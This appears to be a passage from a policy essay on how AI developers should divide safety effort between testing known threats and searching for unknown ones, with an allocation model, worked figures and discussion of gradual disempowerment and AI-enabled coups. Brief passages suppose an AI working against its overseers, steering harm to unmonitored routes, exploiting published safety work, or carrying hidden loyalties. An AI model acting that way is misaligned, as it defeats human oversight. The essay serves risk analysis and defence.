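Ranking threats by expected harm leaves out any threat that nobody has described, so in practice that threat counts as zero. Brookings' *Rise of the Futurists* (2020) similarly argues that national security officials round very small probabilities down to zero, and that thinking in probabilities draws their attention to problems they already know. People who favour a broad search can agree that biological weapons and cyberattacks are as dangerous as OpenAI and Anthropic believe. But they argue that a list made today probably omits a threat of comparable size, and that hardly anyone is looking for it.

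### The list that experts would have made in 1930

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord imagines asking the scientific establishment of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years, meaning those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The scientists would have left out nuclear weapons, because fission was not discovered until 1938, engineered pandemics, because genetic engineering was three decades away, and artificial intelligence, because there were no computers. A few might have known the theory, dating from 1896, that human activity could warm the climate, but it began to win support only in the 1960s.

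*The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (Dickens, 2020) bases an argument about priorities on the following thought experiment. Asteroids and supervolcanoes have threatened people throughout history, and they now look the least likely to end civilisation. Nuclear war and climate change became possible in the twentieth century and look more likely to do so. Engineered pandemics and AI that escapes human control, which Ord classed as risks of the future, look even more likely. If the trend continues, the next risks people discover will be worse than the ones they know. Ord thinks unforeseen technological risks are about as likely as engineered pandemics to cause an existential catastrophe within a century.

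Some unknown risks may already be possible. Governments had nuclear weapons from 1945, but scientists took nearly forty years to realise that a nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter". The weapons were already a recognised danger, but nobody had noticed this way they might threaten the whole species.

Dickens is at most 50% confident in his own argument and sets out several objections. The only one he finds compelling is that AI may matter more than any undiscovered technology, because it could determine who controls the future. Another is that the trend may be an illusion. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries of asteroids, so the chance of extinction by asteroid in any one century must be small. There is no such record to limit estimates of the risk from new technologies, and the newest risks may look worst only because people know least about them. Dickens replies that most of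 human history is a poor guide to a world with modern technology, and that the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once. His reply gives good reason to take modern risks seriously, but it does not show that each new discovery tends to be worse than the last.

The scientists in Ord's thought experiment also have to foresee a century of threats, which is more than an AI developer needs to do. OpenAI or Anthropic can revise its list every year. A committee that first met in 1930 and then met annually could have added nuclear weapons in 1939, six years before anyone used one. Advocates of search reply that AI may allow much less time between discovery and harm, since a company can release a new model to millions of people within weeks of finishing it. They also argue that a committee can add only the threats that somebody brings to it. OpenAI still reviews its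 categories, but it no longer promises to search for new candidates.

It is also unclear what counts as an unknown risk. Stefan Schubert, commenting on the essay, suggested that few risks may fall outside Ord's categories, because categories such as "unaligned artificial intelligence" are so broad, though people may still find new routes to catastrophe within them. Dickens had tried to settle the matter by writing a complete taxonomy of possible catastrophes, but he gave up after about a dozen entries, one of which was "global loss of motivation to reproduce". He could not tell from such broad entries where the danger would come from, and a detailed version would probably have been too large to manage. If Schubert is right, most of what remains to be found is such routes, which deep testing can also uncover.

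### A threat that may go where nobody is looking

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023), an early case for the kind of testing that safety frameworks now require, gives two reasons such tests will miss things. Nobody can fully predict before release how a model will behave, because users may find new applications or new ways of prompting it, and it may end up working among other AI systems. It is also hard to foresee every plausible route to extreme harm, especially with "highly capable models, which could find creative strategies for achieving their goals". Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues quote both points in *Dark Speculation* (2025), but they consider it impossible, rather than hard, to foresee every route.

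Advocates of search can also argue from creative strategies, which Ord's examples do not involve. Unlike an asteroid, an AI system working against its overseers might choose where to strike. Carpenter and colleagues note that such a system may be more likely to do harm in ways that humans have not imagined, because its overseers are not prepared to detect them. Human attackers also avoid the best-defended route. Against such an opponent, each new defence against a known threat shifts some of the danger to unknown ones, so deep testing of known threats averts less harm than it seems to.

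The value of guarding against known threats depends partly on whether the opponent knows what the defenders are watching and can switch to something else. A terrorist who can follow only one recipe can't switch, but a capable AI model trained on most published work on AI safety might be able to. Publishing every newly found threat would help such a model, so Carpenter and colleagues think some scenarios should stay secret, even though secrecy makes it harder for researchers to pool their work.

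### Why the first searchers should find the most

Most searches turn up the easy finds first. The first person to read the logs of AI agents at work will notice odd behaviour that happens every day, while the tenth will be looking for behaviour that happens once a year. So if almost nobody is searching for new threats, another person doing so should discover more than another biologist would on an established team that tests AI for weapons risks.

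There is decent evidence that almost nobody is searching, at least officially. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve developers at or near zero on their written commitments to identify unknown risks. Among people who study existential risk, Dickens found only one earlier set of estimates, by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, that included a separate estimate for unknown risks. Matthew van der Merwe objected that philosophers had considered the subject. John Leslie had warned of "a nasty surprise like the Antarctic ozone hole", and in 2002 Nick Bostrom had called for a catch-all category. Van der Merwe is right that the idea was familiar, but reserving a category for unknown risks takes much less work than looking for them.

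Still, a problem can go unstudied because people overlooked it or because they tried it and found nothing they could do. Dickens thinks known risks look more tractable and notes that the world badly neglects them too. Neglect therefore favours exploration only if work on the listed threats is further into diminishing returns than exploration is. Developers are still unsure about their biology results, which suggests that this work may not be very far along.

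Academics, hackers, journalists and ordinary users also try strange things with AI models every day. They publish many of the problems that are easy to find without any developer paying for the work, so a paid search is valuable only for what it adds to this unofficial searching.

### Putting a price on events that have not happened

*Dark Speculation* gives that last quantity a symbol and builds a model around it. Its lead author, Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has long studied drug regulation, begins by contrasting AI with drugs. When a company tests a new medicine, doctors may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to detect it. With advanced AI, analysts don't know the odds of harm or even all the kinds of harm that could occur. That leaves them prone to what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the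 habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst thing in memory.

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that "God alone knows". Events move in one direction, from unimagined to imagined to observed. A society that never speculates finds out about many of them by suffering them. The authors want to move events into the imagined group sooner, in repeated rounds:

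1. Scenario writers describe one catastrophe in detail, including who acts, where, and in what order.
2. Underwriters, the specialists who price risks for insurers, read the text and estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for events that have really happened.
4. The organisers combine the estimates for imagined and observed events, and publish them with the scenario.
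5. The writers begin another scenario.

The writers and the underwriters work separately because someone who has spent weeks making a catastrophe vivid is likely to overrate its chances. An independent underwriter can read the same text and put the probability close to zero, so Carpenter and colleagues expect the procedure to calm unfounded fears as well as uncover neglected threats.

Their main result compares an analyst who uses this procedure with one who does not. Take a single imagined risk. Let λ (lambda) be its yearly rate and ξ (xi) its mean loss, so that the analyst who speculates counts an expected loss of λξ a year. The other analyst might still hear of the risk by chance. If π is the probability of that, this analyst counts πλξ on average, and the shortfall is:

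**(1 − π)λξ**

Suppose the event happens once every fifty years on average (λ = 0.02) and costs $500 billion, and the analyst who does not speculate has a one-in-five chance of noticing the risk (π = 0.2). The full expected loss is 0.02 × $500 billion, or $10 billion a year. On average, that analyst counts $2 billion of it and misses $8 billion, and these shortfalls add up when there are several such risks.

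The second analyst also underestimates how much losses could vary from year to year. The size of the event matters more here, because the missing variance grows with the square of the loss. An event that costs $5 billion and happens twice a year has the same expected annual loss as the one above, $10 billion. But if each event's cost is fixed, leaving out the rare one removes a hundred times as much variance as leaving out the frequent one. An analyst who overlooks rare, enormous events will therefore conclude that losses are much less heavy-tailed than they are.

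The result is close to plain arithmetic, since leaving items out of a sum makes the total smaller. The formula also measures the shortfall against the speculating analyst's own estimate, which may be wrong. If the underwriters set λ ten times too high, the true expected loss is $1 billion a year and the second analyst misses only $0.8 billion. No one can check the estimate against past events, because the event has never happened. Carpenter and colleagues assume that such errors average out to zero, making the estimates less precise without pushing them up or down. That assumption fails if writers prefer dramatic stories or the underwriters share a blind spot, and the authors acknowledge that scenario writing may have such biases. Both analysts also leave out any threat that no one has imagined yet.

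The authors also allow for the possibility that people who do not speculate still get better at noticing risks. If π rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the shortfall in the example drops from $8 billion to $4 billion. Speculation is then most valuable in the early rounds and may become less so later, which fits the argument from neglect. However, this decline follows from an assumption that is not based on data. If AI keeps creating new kinds of risk, the gain from speculation need not shrink, and it might be worth speculating indefinitely.

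The model is relevant to the complaint that an open search has no natural end. Its organisers pay for another round as long as the expected benefit of that round exceeds its cost, and the authors prove that a best policy of this form exists. To apply this rule, a manager would have to estimate the value of discovering the next unimagined catastrophe. The manager does not have that number, and Carpenter and colleagues admit that such expectations could easily change.

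### Proposals from 2026

Part of the procedure already exists. Congress created a federal programme to share the cost of terrorism insurance after the attacks of September 2001, and since 2016 the US Treasury has used it to ask insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One year's scenario was a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium in Atlanta, and the Treasury specified the street corner, time of day and wind direction. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Insurers estimated that one imagined attack on nuclear power plants would cause more than $240 billion in losses.

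In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the US government to run the same exercise for AI catastrophes. They wrote in August, four months after the Treasury Secretary and the Federal Reserve chair called in the leading banks to discuss Anthropic's Claude Mythos. They take that meeting as a sign that nobody was prepared. The terrorism programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year. All but the smallest insurers must take part, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. Estimates in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, suggest that more than 700 companies took part in 2017. By comparison, scenario exercises at the Lloyd's insurance market in 2023 relied on 57 underwriting firms.

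At that price, the exercise would not have to uncover much to be worthwhile. But the Treasury mainly asks insurers how much an event would cost, so the existing exercise estimates ξ but not λ. Carpenter and his two co-authors expect underwriting to play down the least plausible catastrophes, which it can do only if insurers are also asked for probabilities in the AI version. Those will be much harder to give. Carpenter and his co-authors name the lack of historical data as the core obstacle to insuring AI, and *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers pulling back from AI. The Treasury also writes only one scenario a year, which is slow for a technology whose developers release new models every few weeks. And an AI catastrophe could spread across the world and set off others, which a scenario about one city does not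 capture. Carpenter and his co-authors concede this last point but argue for experimenting anyway, because insuring terrorism also looked hopeless in the autumn of 2001.

In *Cyber attacks?* (2026), the management scholars Simon Blanchette and Emmanuelle Vaast want developers to make looking ahead a habit when they test and govern their models. They wrote in September, after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower gains in AI capability. They contrast "structured anticipatory thinking" with patching each failure after it happens. The term was already used in psychology. Klein, Snowden and Chew, in *Anticipatory Thinking*, define it as imagining how unexpected events may affect plans and practices, and say people do it when they suspect their margin for error has become too small.

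A developer can act on this advice, for instance by asking before each test how the model might get round it. The pair's next article, *With AI, ‘We Didn’t Expect This’ Won’t Cut It* (2026), goes further and states that companies have a duty to anticipate all possible scenarios. If Carpenter and his colleagues are right that nobody can foresee every route to harm, no company could fulfil that duty. Its examples, cyberattacks and bioterrorism, are also the two best-known listed threats. A developer could accept most of what Blanchette and Vaast recommend and still look only for new pathways to the threats already on its list.

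The examples in *Dark Speculation* have the same limitation. Besides the car bomb, the paper works through a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Every major developer already tests whether its models help with chemical weapons. Advocates of exploration have designed a plausible way to find unimagined risks, but their published examples are mostly new versions of familiar risks.

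### Large risks that short lists leave out

Dangers that researchers have already described in detail are better evidence that the lists are incomplete. None of the three below has its own entry in the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

The best known is *gradual disempowerment*, the slow loss of human influence that fails OpenAI's criteria because nobody can measure it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper of that name that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions depend less on people, and people lose the leverage that kept institutions responsive. The losses can reinforce one another, for example when companies that profit from automation use the money to lobby for rules that speed it up. This can happen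 without any AI system deceiving anyone. Each step may look sensible to the people who take it, and by the time they object, they may no longer have the power to reverse the process.

Harms can also accumulate. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a single decisive AI catastrophe from an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions, such as manipulated information, insecure systems and economic shocks, weaken a society until a further shock makes it collapse. A law with thresholds for single incidents does not cover this accumulated harm. California's law, for example, applies its thresholds of $1 billion in property damage and 50 casualties to each incident separately. A thousand incidents that each destroyed $900 million of property and hurt nobody would all fall below both thresholds, despite destroying $900 billion of property in total.

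*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a more deliberate danger. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and these subordinates can refuse. A leader with AI systems that could do the same work would need far fewer people. The paper warns about AI built to obey one person, hidden loyalties in systems that a whole government uses, and a small group, possibly the leadership of an AI company, keeping the most capable models for itself. OpenAI's framework has the same gap for a chief executive who gives orders to an obedient model as for an army that uses one under contract. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage might cover a model that acts covertly on a hidden loyalty, but probably not one that openly follows the instructions of someone entitled to give them.

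In all three cases the harm depends on how a society uses AI or who controls it, so a developer testing one model before release would see little of it. The gaps in the lists therefore follow a pattern, and people looking for undescribed risks could start with other harms that testing a single model would not reveal.

Supporters of a short list can reply that nobody has shown how large these risks are. The case for each is an argument about how the harm could happen, without a probability estimate that would persuade a sceptic. They can also say that finding these risks took no open-ended search. Academics and independent researchers have already described them in papers, which a developer could read and act on now. Work on gradual disempowerment would involve inventing ways to measure it, and work on AI-assisted coups would involve setting rules on who may give a model which orders. This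 work is different from searching for new threats, although either would take staff away from the listed ones.

Even a search for new threats could miss gradual ones. *Dark Speculation* models sudden catastrophes and deliberately leaves out risks that change slowly, so a government that adopted its method unaltered would produce scenarios about attacks and collapses but none about gradual disempowerment.

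### Whether anyone can prepare for an unknown risk

Many people accept that unknown risks may be large but see no use in worrying about them. A biologist can design a test for whether an AI model helps with pathogens, but nobody can design one for a threat nobody has thought of. If no work can reduce a risk, the marginal return on that work is zero, however large the risk is.

Advocates of exploration answer that once somebody finds a risk, it is no longer unknown. A detailed scenario also tends to show where someone could interrupt the harm. In the subway example, a developer could watch for the requests that such a terrorist would have to make, and a match could prompt the security services to check laboratories and warn the transport authorities. Carpenter and colleagues count such countermeasures among the most important benefits of speculation, though they do not quantify this benefit.

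This answer covers only some unknown risks. Dickens thinks more searching could reveal dangers that are already possible but probably would not help anyone predict those that depend on future technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* draws a similar boundary in response to critics who say that speculation about AI feeds hype, distracts from present harms and rests on predictions that turn out false. It defends speculation about futures that people can understand reasonably well from today's AI and institutions. A search within that boundary is easier to justify to a manager, but it excludes the discoveries that the scientists of 1930 would have needed most.

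The other answer is that some safeguards work whatever the threat turns out to be. Dickens thinks the most straightforward lesson of his argument is to put relatively more effort into making civilisation robust in general, and less into particular known risks. He cites suggestions from Pamlin and Armstrong, such as closer coordination between countries and sensors that would detect many kinds of trouble early. Without knowing what will go wrong, an AI developer can release a model to a small group first, keep the power to withdraw it, and report incidents to other companies. These measures depend on somebody recognising the harm in time to act, and a company cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights for anyone to download.

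General safeguards are a good answer to the objection that nothing can be done about unknown risks, but they are a weaker argument for exploration, because building them does not involve searching for new threats. A developer worried about unknown risks could reasonably assign its next team to incident reporting without expanding either deep testing or exploration. Dickens also raises the option of investing money now and spending it when the danger is clearer. He makes no firm recommendation, writing that unknown risks "do not offer any clear prescriptions" for reducing them.

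Both approaches can use detailed records of what AI agents do. Researchers looking for new threats can check them for behaviour nobody predicted, and operators can use them to stop an agent while it is still doing damage.

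## A model of the split, and the quantities that decide it

Where a developer should assign its next team would depend on marginal returns even if both camps agreed that the listed threats account for 90% of the expected harm from advanced AI. A small model shows how much the answer depends on each assumption. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

### The model

A developer has a fixed budget of staff, time and access to its model. It spends a share x on exploration and the rest, 1 − x, on deep testing. The expected harm that remains is

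**K·exp(−a(1 − x)) + U·[1 − q(1 − exp(−bx))]**

Here exp(−y) is a quantity that equals 1 when y is zero and shrinks towards zero as y grows. The other symbols are:

- K: the expected harm from listed threats if the developer did no further work. It includes new pathways to those threats.
- U: the expected harm from everything else, meaning unlisted and unimagined risks.
- a: how fast deep testing works. If a = 3, spending the whole budget on deep testing would leave 5% of K.
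- b: how fast exploration works. If b = 10, a tenth of the budget achieves 63% of everything exploration could ever achieve. If b = 2, it achieves 18%.
- q: the share of U that search could lead somebody to avert. The rest is harm that nobody would discover in time, or that nobody could stop after discovering it.

Finding a danger prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, so a, b and q all depend partly on what people do with the findings. In the model, enough deep testing could remove nearly all of K, but exploration can never remove more than the share q of U, and this difference favours concentration.

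The exponential form means that each unit of effort removes the same fraction of whatever remains, so returns diminish on both sides. Search theory, the branch of operations research about finding hidden objects, has long used the same curve for the chance of detection. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, thought it fairly realistic in many military applications but saw definite drawbacks in others.

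### Where the last unit of effort averts equal harm

Moving a sliver of the budget from deep testing to exploration increases the harm from listed threats at the rate aK·exp(−a(1 − x)). It reduces the other harm at the rate qbU·exp(−bx). As long as the reduction is larger than the increase, the developer should keep moving effort. It should stop when the two are equal:

**aK·exp(−a(1 − x)) = qbU·exp(−bx)**

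Taking natural logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives the best share:

**x = [a + ln(qbU / aK)] / (a + b)**

If the formula gives a negative number, the best share for exploration is zero. Exploration deserves some effort only if qbU is larger than aK·exp(−a), that is, if the first unit of search averts more harm than the last unit of deep testing would if the whole budget went to deep testing. A large K raises the return on deep testing, but exp(−a) can greatly reduce it. So even when a known threat accounts for most of the expected harm, the next team may avert more harm by searching for new threats.

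If K = 90, U = 10, a = 3, b = 10 and q = 0.5, spending the whole budget on deep testing cuts harm from listed threats from 90 to 4.5. But the last percentage point of the budget averts only about 0.14, while the first percentage point spent on exploration would avert about 0.48. The best share for exploration is about 10%.

The table varies one assumption at a time, keeping q at 0.5 and the total harm at 100.

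| Illustrative case | K | U | a | b | Best share for exploration | Harm left with no exploration | Harm left at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 90 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 10% | 14.5 | 12.9 |
| Slower search | 90 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0% | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| More effective testing | 90 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 23% | 10.2 | 6.4 |
| More harm off the list | 60 | 40 | 3 | 10 | 24% | 43.0 | 28.0 |

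When search is slow, the developer should do no exploration, even though a tenth of all the harm lies off the list. The first percentage point of the budget moved to exploration would avert only 0.10 points of harm, compared with the 0.14 it would avert in deep testing. If *a* is doubled instead, the listed threats are mostly dealt with, and the developer can spend nearly a quarter of its budget on exploration. Moving 30 points of harm from *K* to *U* has almost the same effect on the split.

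By the same formula, a little exploration is worthwhile in the base case as long as unlisted and unimagined risks make up at least 3% of the harm, so showing that the listed threats dominate isn't enough to justify pure concentration. Showing that search works well isn't enough to justify a large share for exploration either. No value of b pushes the best share for exploration above about 10% in the base case, because a very fast search also finishes quickly. At b = 50 the best share is between 5 and 6%. To justify spending half the budget on exploration, with a, b and q as in the base case, unlisted and unimagined risks would have to make up about 95% of the harm.

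Too much exploration can also lead to more harm than no exploration. In the base case, a developer that spends 25% of its effort on exploration ends up with 14.9 units of harm, slightly more than if it had never searched, and one that spends 50% ends up with 25.1.

Lowering a first reduces the best share for exploration, then raises it. If the whole budget would remove only 63% of the harm from listed threats (a = 1), the share falls to about 4%, because much valuable work on those threats remains. If it would remove only 10% (a = 0.1), the share returns to 18%, because deep testing then achieves too little to be worth all the money. The case for concentrating on listed threats is therefore strongest when deep testing is effective but far from finished.

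The best share for exploration also depends on the size of the budget. Doubling the budget doubles both a and b and raises the best share from 10% to 17%, while halving the budget lowers it to zero. A small company could therefore reasonably do no exploration while a large one with the same beliefs does quite a lot.

### If returns diminish more slowly

The exponential curve suits repeatable tasks that people know how to do, but much safety work is research on problems whose difficulty nobody knows. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that if people can't guess a problem's difficulty even to within a factor of ten, each doubling of effort should add roughly the same chance of success. The return on one more unit of effort is then roughly inversely proportional to the effort already spent. It declines much more slowly than in the exponential model, where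 a = 6 makes further testing nearly worthless.

If both kinds of work have these logarithmic returns, the developer should divide effort in proportion to the harm that another doubling of each would avert. If another doubling of deep testing would avert nine times as much harm as another doubling of exploration, deep testing should get nine times as much effort, which again leaves 10% for exploration. This rule always gives both activities some effort. But Cotton-Barratt intended the logarithmic approximation only for the range of effort in which a solution is plausible, and a tiny search team may be below that range.

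### Learning over time

In the model, the developer knows b and chooses x once. In practice, hardly anyone knows how well a search for new AI threats would work, because so few organisations have tried one seriously. Suppose search is equally likely to work as in the base case or to achieve nothing. The best fixed share is then about 5%. But a year of searching would give some evidence about which is true, and the developer could then move towards 10% or zero. The formula omits the value of that evidence.

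*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) gave this problem its standard name in management research. March uses "exploration" for search, experimentation and discovery, and "exploitation" for refinement, efficiency and execution. An organisation that only explores collects undeveloped ideas and never becomes very good at anything, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a tolerable method and never find a better one.

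March also argued that organisations tend to explore too little. Returns from exploration are less certain, arrive later, and often benefit people other than those who did the work. Returns from exploitation come quickly and are easy to attribute, so an organisation rewards exploitation, gets better at it and earns further returns from it. A biology team that finishes an evaluation before each launch gives managers regular evidence about a, but the managers may wait years for any evidence about b. If March is right, a developer that divides its staff by past results will drift towards deep testing, whether or not that is the best use of its staff.

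In one of his simulations, an organisation and its 50 members hold beliefs about 30 features of the world, each with two possible values. The organisation learns from members who know more than it does, and the members gradually adopt its beliefs. When members adopt its beliefs slowly, the organisation ends up knowing more, because it can learn only from people who still disagree with it. A developer might therefore do better to recruit people from outside to search for new threats, or to keep the searchers apart from the teams that maintain its list of known threats.

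Martin Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) gives an exact rule for a related problem. In its example, a company can research two production processes but will use only one. The "alpha" process costs 15 to research and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The "omega" process costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. Taken alone, alpha is worth 55.5 and omega 19.7, after discounting at 10% per period. But the company should research omega first, because it can stop without paying for alpha if omega succeeds and can still research alpha if omega fails.

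Weitzman's general rule gives each option a *reservation price*, the guaranteed reward at which the searcher would be indifferent between taking the reward and investigating the option. The searcher investigates the option with the highest price first and stops once the best reward found so far exceeds every remaining price. For an option that either succeeds or yields nothing, without discounting, the price is the expected net gain divided by the probability of success. If two options each have an expected net gain of 10, one that succeeds half the time has a price of 20, and one that succeeds one time in ten has a price of 100. When expected net gains are equal, the searcher therefore investigates the option less likely to succeed first.

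The search for unimagined threats only partly resembles the omega process. Weitzman's company collects just the best reward, whereas a developer that averts a pandemic and a financial crash benefits from both. If the benefits add up, much of the reason for trying long shots first disappears. That reason remains to the extent that a discovery would redirect the whole programme, for example if searchers found a threat so large that the biology staff should drop their work and join them. Weitzman also assumed that the searcher knows every option and the odds for each, and he warned that his rule does not readily generalise.

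*Sequential Learning with Endogenous Consideration Sets* (Pavan and Fershtman, 2020) relaxes the assumption that the searcher has a complete list. The decision-maker can either study an option already on the list or search for new ones, and searching has its own reservation price. If search keeps yielding options of the same or better quality, the decision-maker never goes back to the old ones. If search gets less productive over time, the decision-maker expands the list, later returns to options left on hold, and may expand the list again. A developer would alternate in a similar way if the easiest new threats turned up first. The developer would still need some idea of the odds of finding something, and Carpenter and colleagues face the same difficulty in deciding whether to pay for another round of scenarios.

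Maji and Ghose Chowdhury apply this kind of reasoning to AI testing in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026). They replayed 824 recorded trials in which an agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, handled 70 airline customer-service tasks. They weighted each failure by its consequences, from 1 for a failed lookup to 5 for a mistake with an irreversible action. With 50 trials, a tester who spread them evenly found 25% of the weighted failures that a tester with perfect hindsight could have found. A tester who learned from each result and kept testing tasks that were still uncertain found 86%.

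Much of that gain came from concentrating on tasks already known to matter. A simpler rule, which ranked tasks by consequences and observed failure rate and picked at random one time in ten, found 82%. At 300 trials the gap was larger. The method that accounted for uncertainty in its estimates found 90%, while the simpler rule still found about 82%. This fits the model's result that a larger budget justifies more exploration. However, the experiment only tested exploration within a fixed list of 70 tasks, so no method could have discovered a new one.

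### Work that serves both purposes

The model treats each hour as either deep testing or exploration, but testers who attack an AI system's biology safeguards may also notice unrelated behaviour that nobody predicted. If each hour of deep testing does a tenth as much searching as an hour of dedicated exploration, the best share for dedicated exploration in the base case drops from 10% to about 2%. Exploration can also help with listed threats by revealing new pathways to them. If each hour of exploration does half as much against listed threats as an hour of deep testing, the best share rises to about 17%.

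So a developer might change the answer more by changing how its teams work than by moving people between them. It could give testers time to follow up odd results and someone to report them to. Stelling and colleagues recommend something close to this in their assessment of Nvidia's framework. They want Nvidia to do open-ended red teaming and, when that reveals a new risk or pathway, to remodel the other risks affected by it.

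General safeguards, such as limited releases and incident reporting, are a third use for the budget, and the model has no term for them. They could reduce K and U together. *Defense in depth*, a reference entry on protection against human extinction, divides such protection into layers of prevention, response and resilience. It notes that if the chances of a threat getting past each layer multiply together, halving any one of them halves the total risk. In the base case, at the best split, a percentage point of the budget spent on general safeguards would have to remove about 1.4% of the remaining harm to match the same effort spent on testing or search. That does not look impossible, and a developer should make the comparison before it assigns a new team to testing or search.

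### Teams too small to be useful

Exploration, like deep testing, may have a minimum useful size. If the first 5% of the budget goes on setting up the search and finds nothing, the best share for exploration in the base case rises from 10% to 14% to cover the set-up cost. If the set-up takes more than about 8%, the best share drops straight to zero. Near that point, people with almost the same beliefs could reasonably disagree about whether to have a substantial team or none.

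The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proposed a general version of this argument in 1984. A little information may be worth nothing because it isn't enough to change what anyone does. Chade and Schlee (2000) conclude in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* that the returns to such information must increase over some range, unless it is useless in any quantity. A developer in that range should either gather more information or stop gathering it.

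But the value of the first few researchers depends on what kind of information they look for. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures the quantity of information by how far it is expected to move someone's beliefs. The first unit has positive value if the decision-maker gets the most useful information of that quantity, but it is almost always worthless if they get the least useful. Ten researchers who make managers slightly more worried about ten subjects may change no decisions, while two with a small chance of convincingly demonstrating one serious danger could be valuable even if they usually find nothing. A small search team should therefore choose investigations that could settle a decision.

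### When to do the work

The model covers a single period, but threats arrive at different times. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) asks how a safety researcher should divide effort between AI that arrives within twenty years and AI that arrives in the fifty years after that. He values extra work on a risk as the probability of facing the risk multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it. With logarithmic returns, that chance is inversely proportional to the total work people will do before they need the solution. A risk that comes early will have received less work, so each extra unit of work is more likely to solve it.

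He gathered rough estimates from colleagues. The median view was that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI. But work on the early case would be 1.5 times as relevant, because people could see more clearly what was needed, and the later case would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on later AI. When he assumed instead that work today attracts more work later, work on the later case was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one. He didn't take either figure literally, and individual estimates varied enough to reverse the result.

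Cyberattack is an early risk in this sense, since AI models can already find and exploit flaws in well-defended systems. Risks that depend on technology nobody has built will probably come late, and later researchers will know more about them. Timing therefore favours deep testing over the more speculative kind of exploration. But it also favours searching for undiscovered dangers in models people already use, since those dangers may arrive soon and almost nobody has worked on them.

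In an essay on the timing of work against existential risk, Ord argues for postponing specific research because people are "nearsighted" about distant threats, so early work may address the wrong risk or take the wrong approach. He thought it quite plausible that such research would have less than a tenth of the value it would have later. Work that sets the direction of later effort is better done early, because an earlier correction prevents more misdirected work. Ord also allows for some early specialist research if it helps people learn which risks are credible. A small search team serves that purpose, so it has a reason to start before its subject looks urgent.

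Ord wrote that essay when he expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, he put the median date for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. He recommends that governments and academics do more to prepare for an early arrival, but he also defends projects that take years to produce results. If there is a one-in-five chance that AI transforms the world within five years, a five-year project keeps about 80% of its expected value. Building a field of research on undiscovered AI risks could be such a project.

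What researchers learn early also stays useful. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models whether extra computing power for safety research should come from a developer's customers or from its research into more capable models. Like the model above, Gan's compares what one more unit from each source would achieve. If the computing power comes from customers, his baseline assumptions favour doing more of the safety work early, because what researchers learn reduces every later danger. Gan treats safety research as a single activity, so his result applies to deep testing as much as to exploration. It favours whichever produces knowledge that will still be useful for later models.

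### Mixed positions

Very few of these cases call for putting all the effort on one side. A developer that accepts the base case would do mostly deep testing and keep a small ongoing search for new threats, with perhaps one safety researcher in ten assigned to it. This split follows from assuming that the listed threats account for nine-tenths of the harm, that deep testing has diminishing returns, and that a first search would find things quickly.

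Someone who thinks the people testing known threats in depth already notice most surprises would fund few dedicated searchers and give the testers more freedom. Someone unsure whether search works at all would fund a trial with a budget larger than the set-up cost, then reconsider the search budget after seeing the results. Several small companies might each be right not to explore alone, but they could pay for a shared team, since a newly discovered threat is often relevant to all of them. Each company would still have to test its own models for the known threats.

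Putting all the effort into the listed threats is still coherent for someone who believes that search is slow, that little can be done about what it finds, or that those threats still need far more work. Putting most of the effort into search requires more extreme assumptions, at least with exponential returns. Either nearly all the harm must come from threats that are not on the list, or deep testing must achieve very little.

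Which of these positions is right depends on four empirical questions. How are severe harms distributed, and how much of the total do the listed threats account for? Did people foresee the largest past harms, or could they have if they had looked? Have the surprises in AI so far been new kinds of harm, or new ways of causing harms already on the list? And how much harm would one more unit of effort avert if it went to testing, compared with search?

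## How severe harms are distributed, and how much the listed threats account for

Wars vary far more in severity than people do in height. The tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, was only about 1.6 times as tall as the average American. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) imagines that Americans kept their average height of 1.7 metres but varied as much as wars do. About 180 million of them would stand 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring them in random order would see long runs of tiny people before reaching one tall enough to change the national average.

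If severe harms from AI have a tail this heavy, it matters a great deal whether the few extreme events come from the listed threats.

### The arithmetic of a heavy tail

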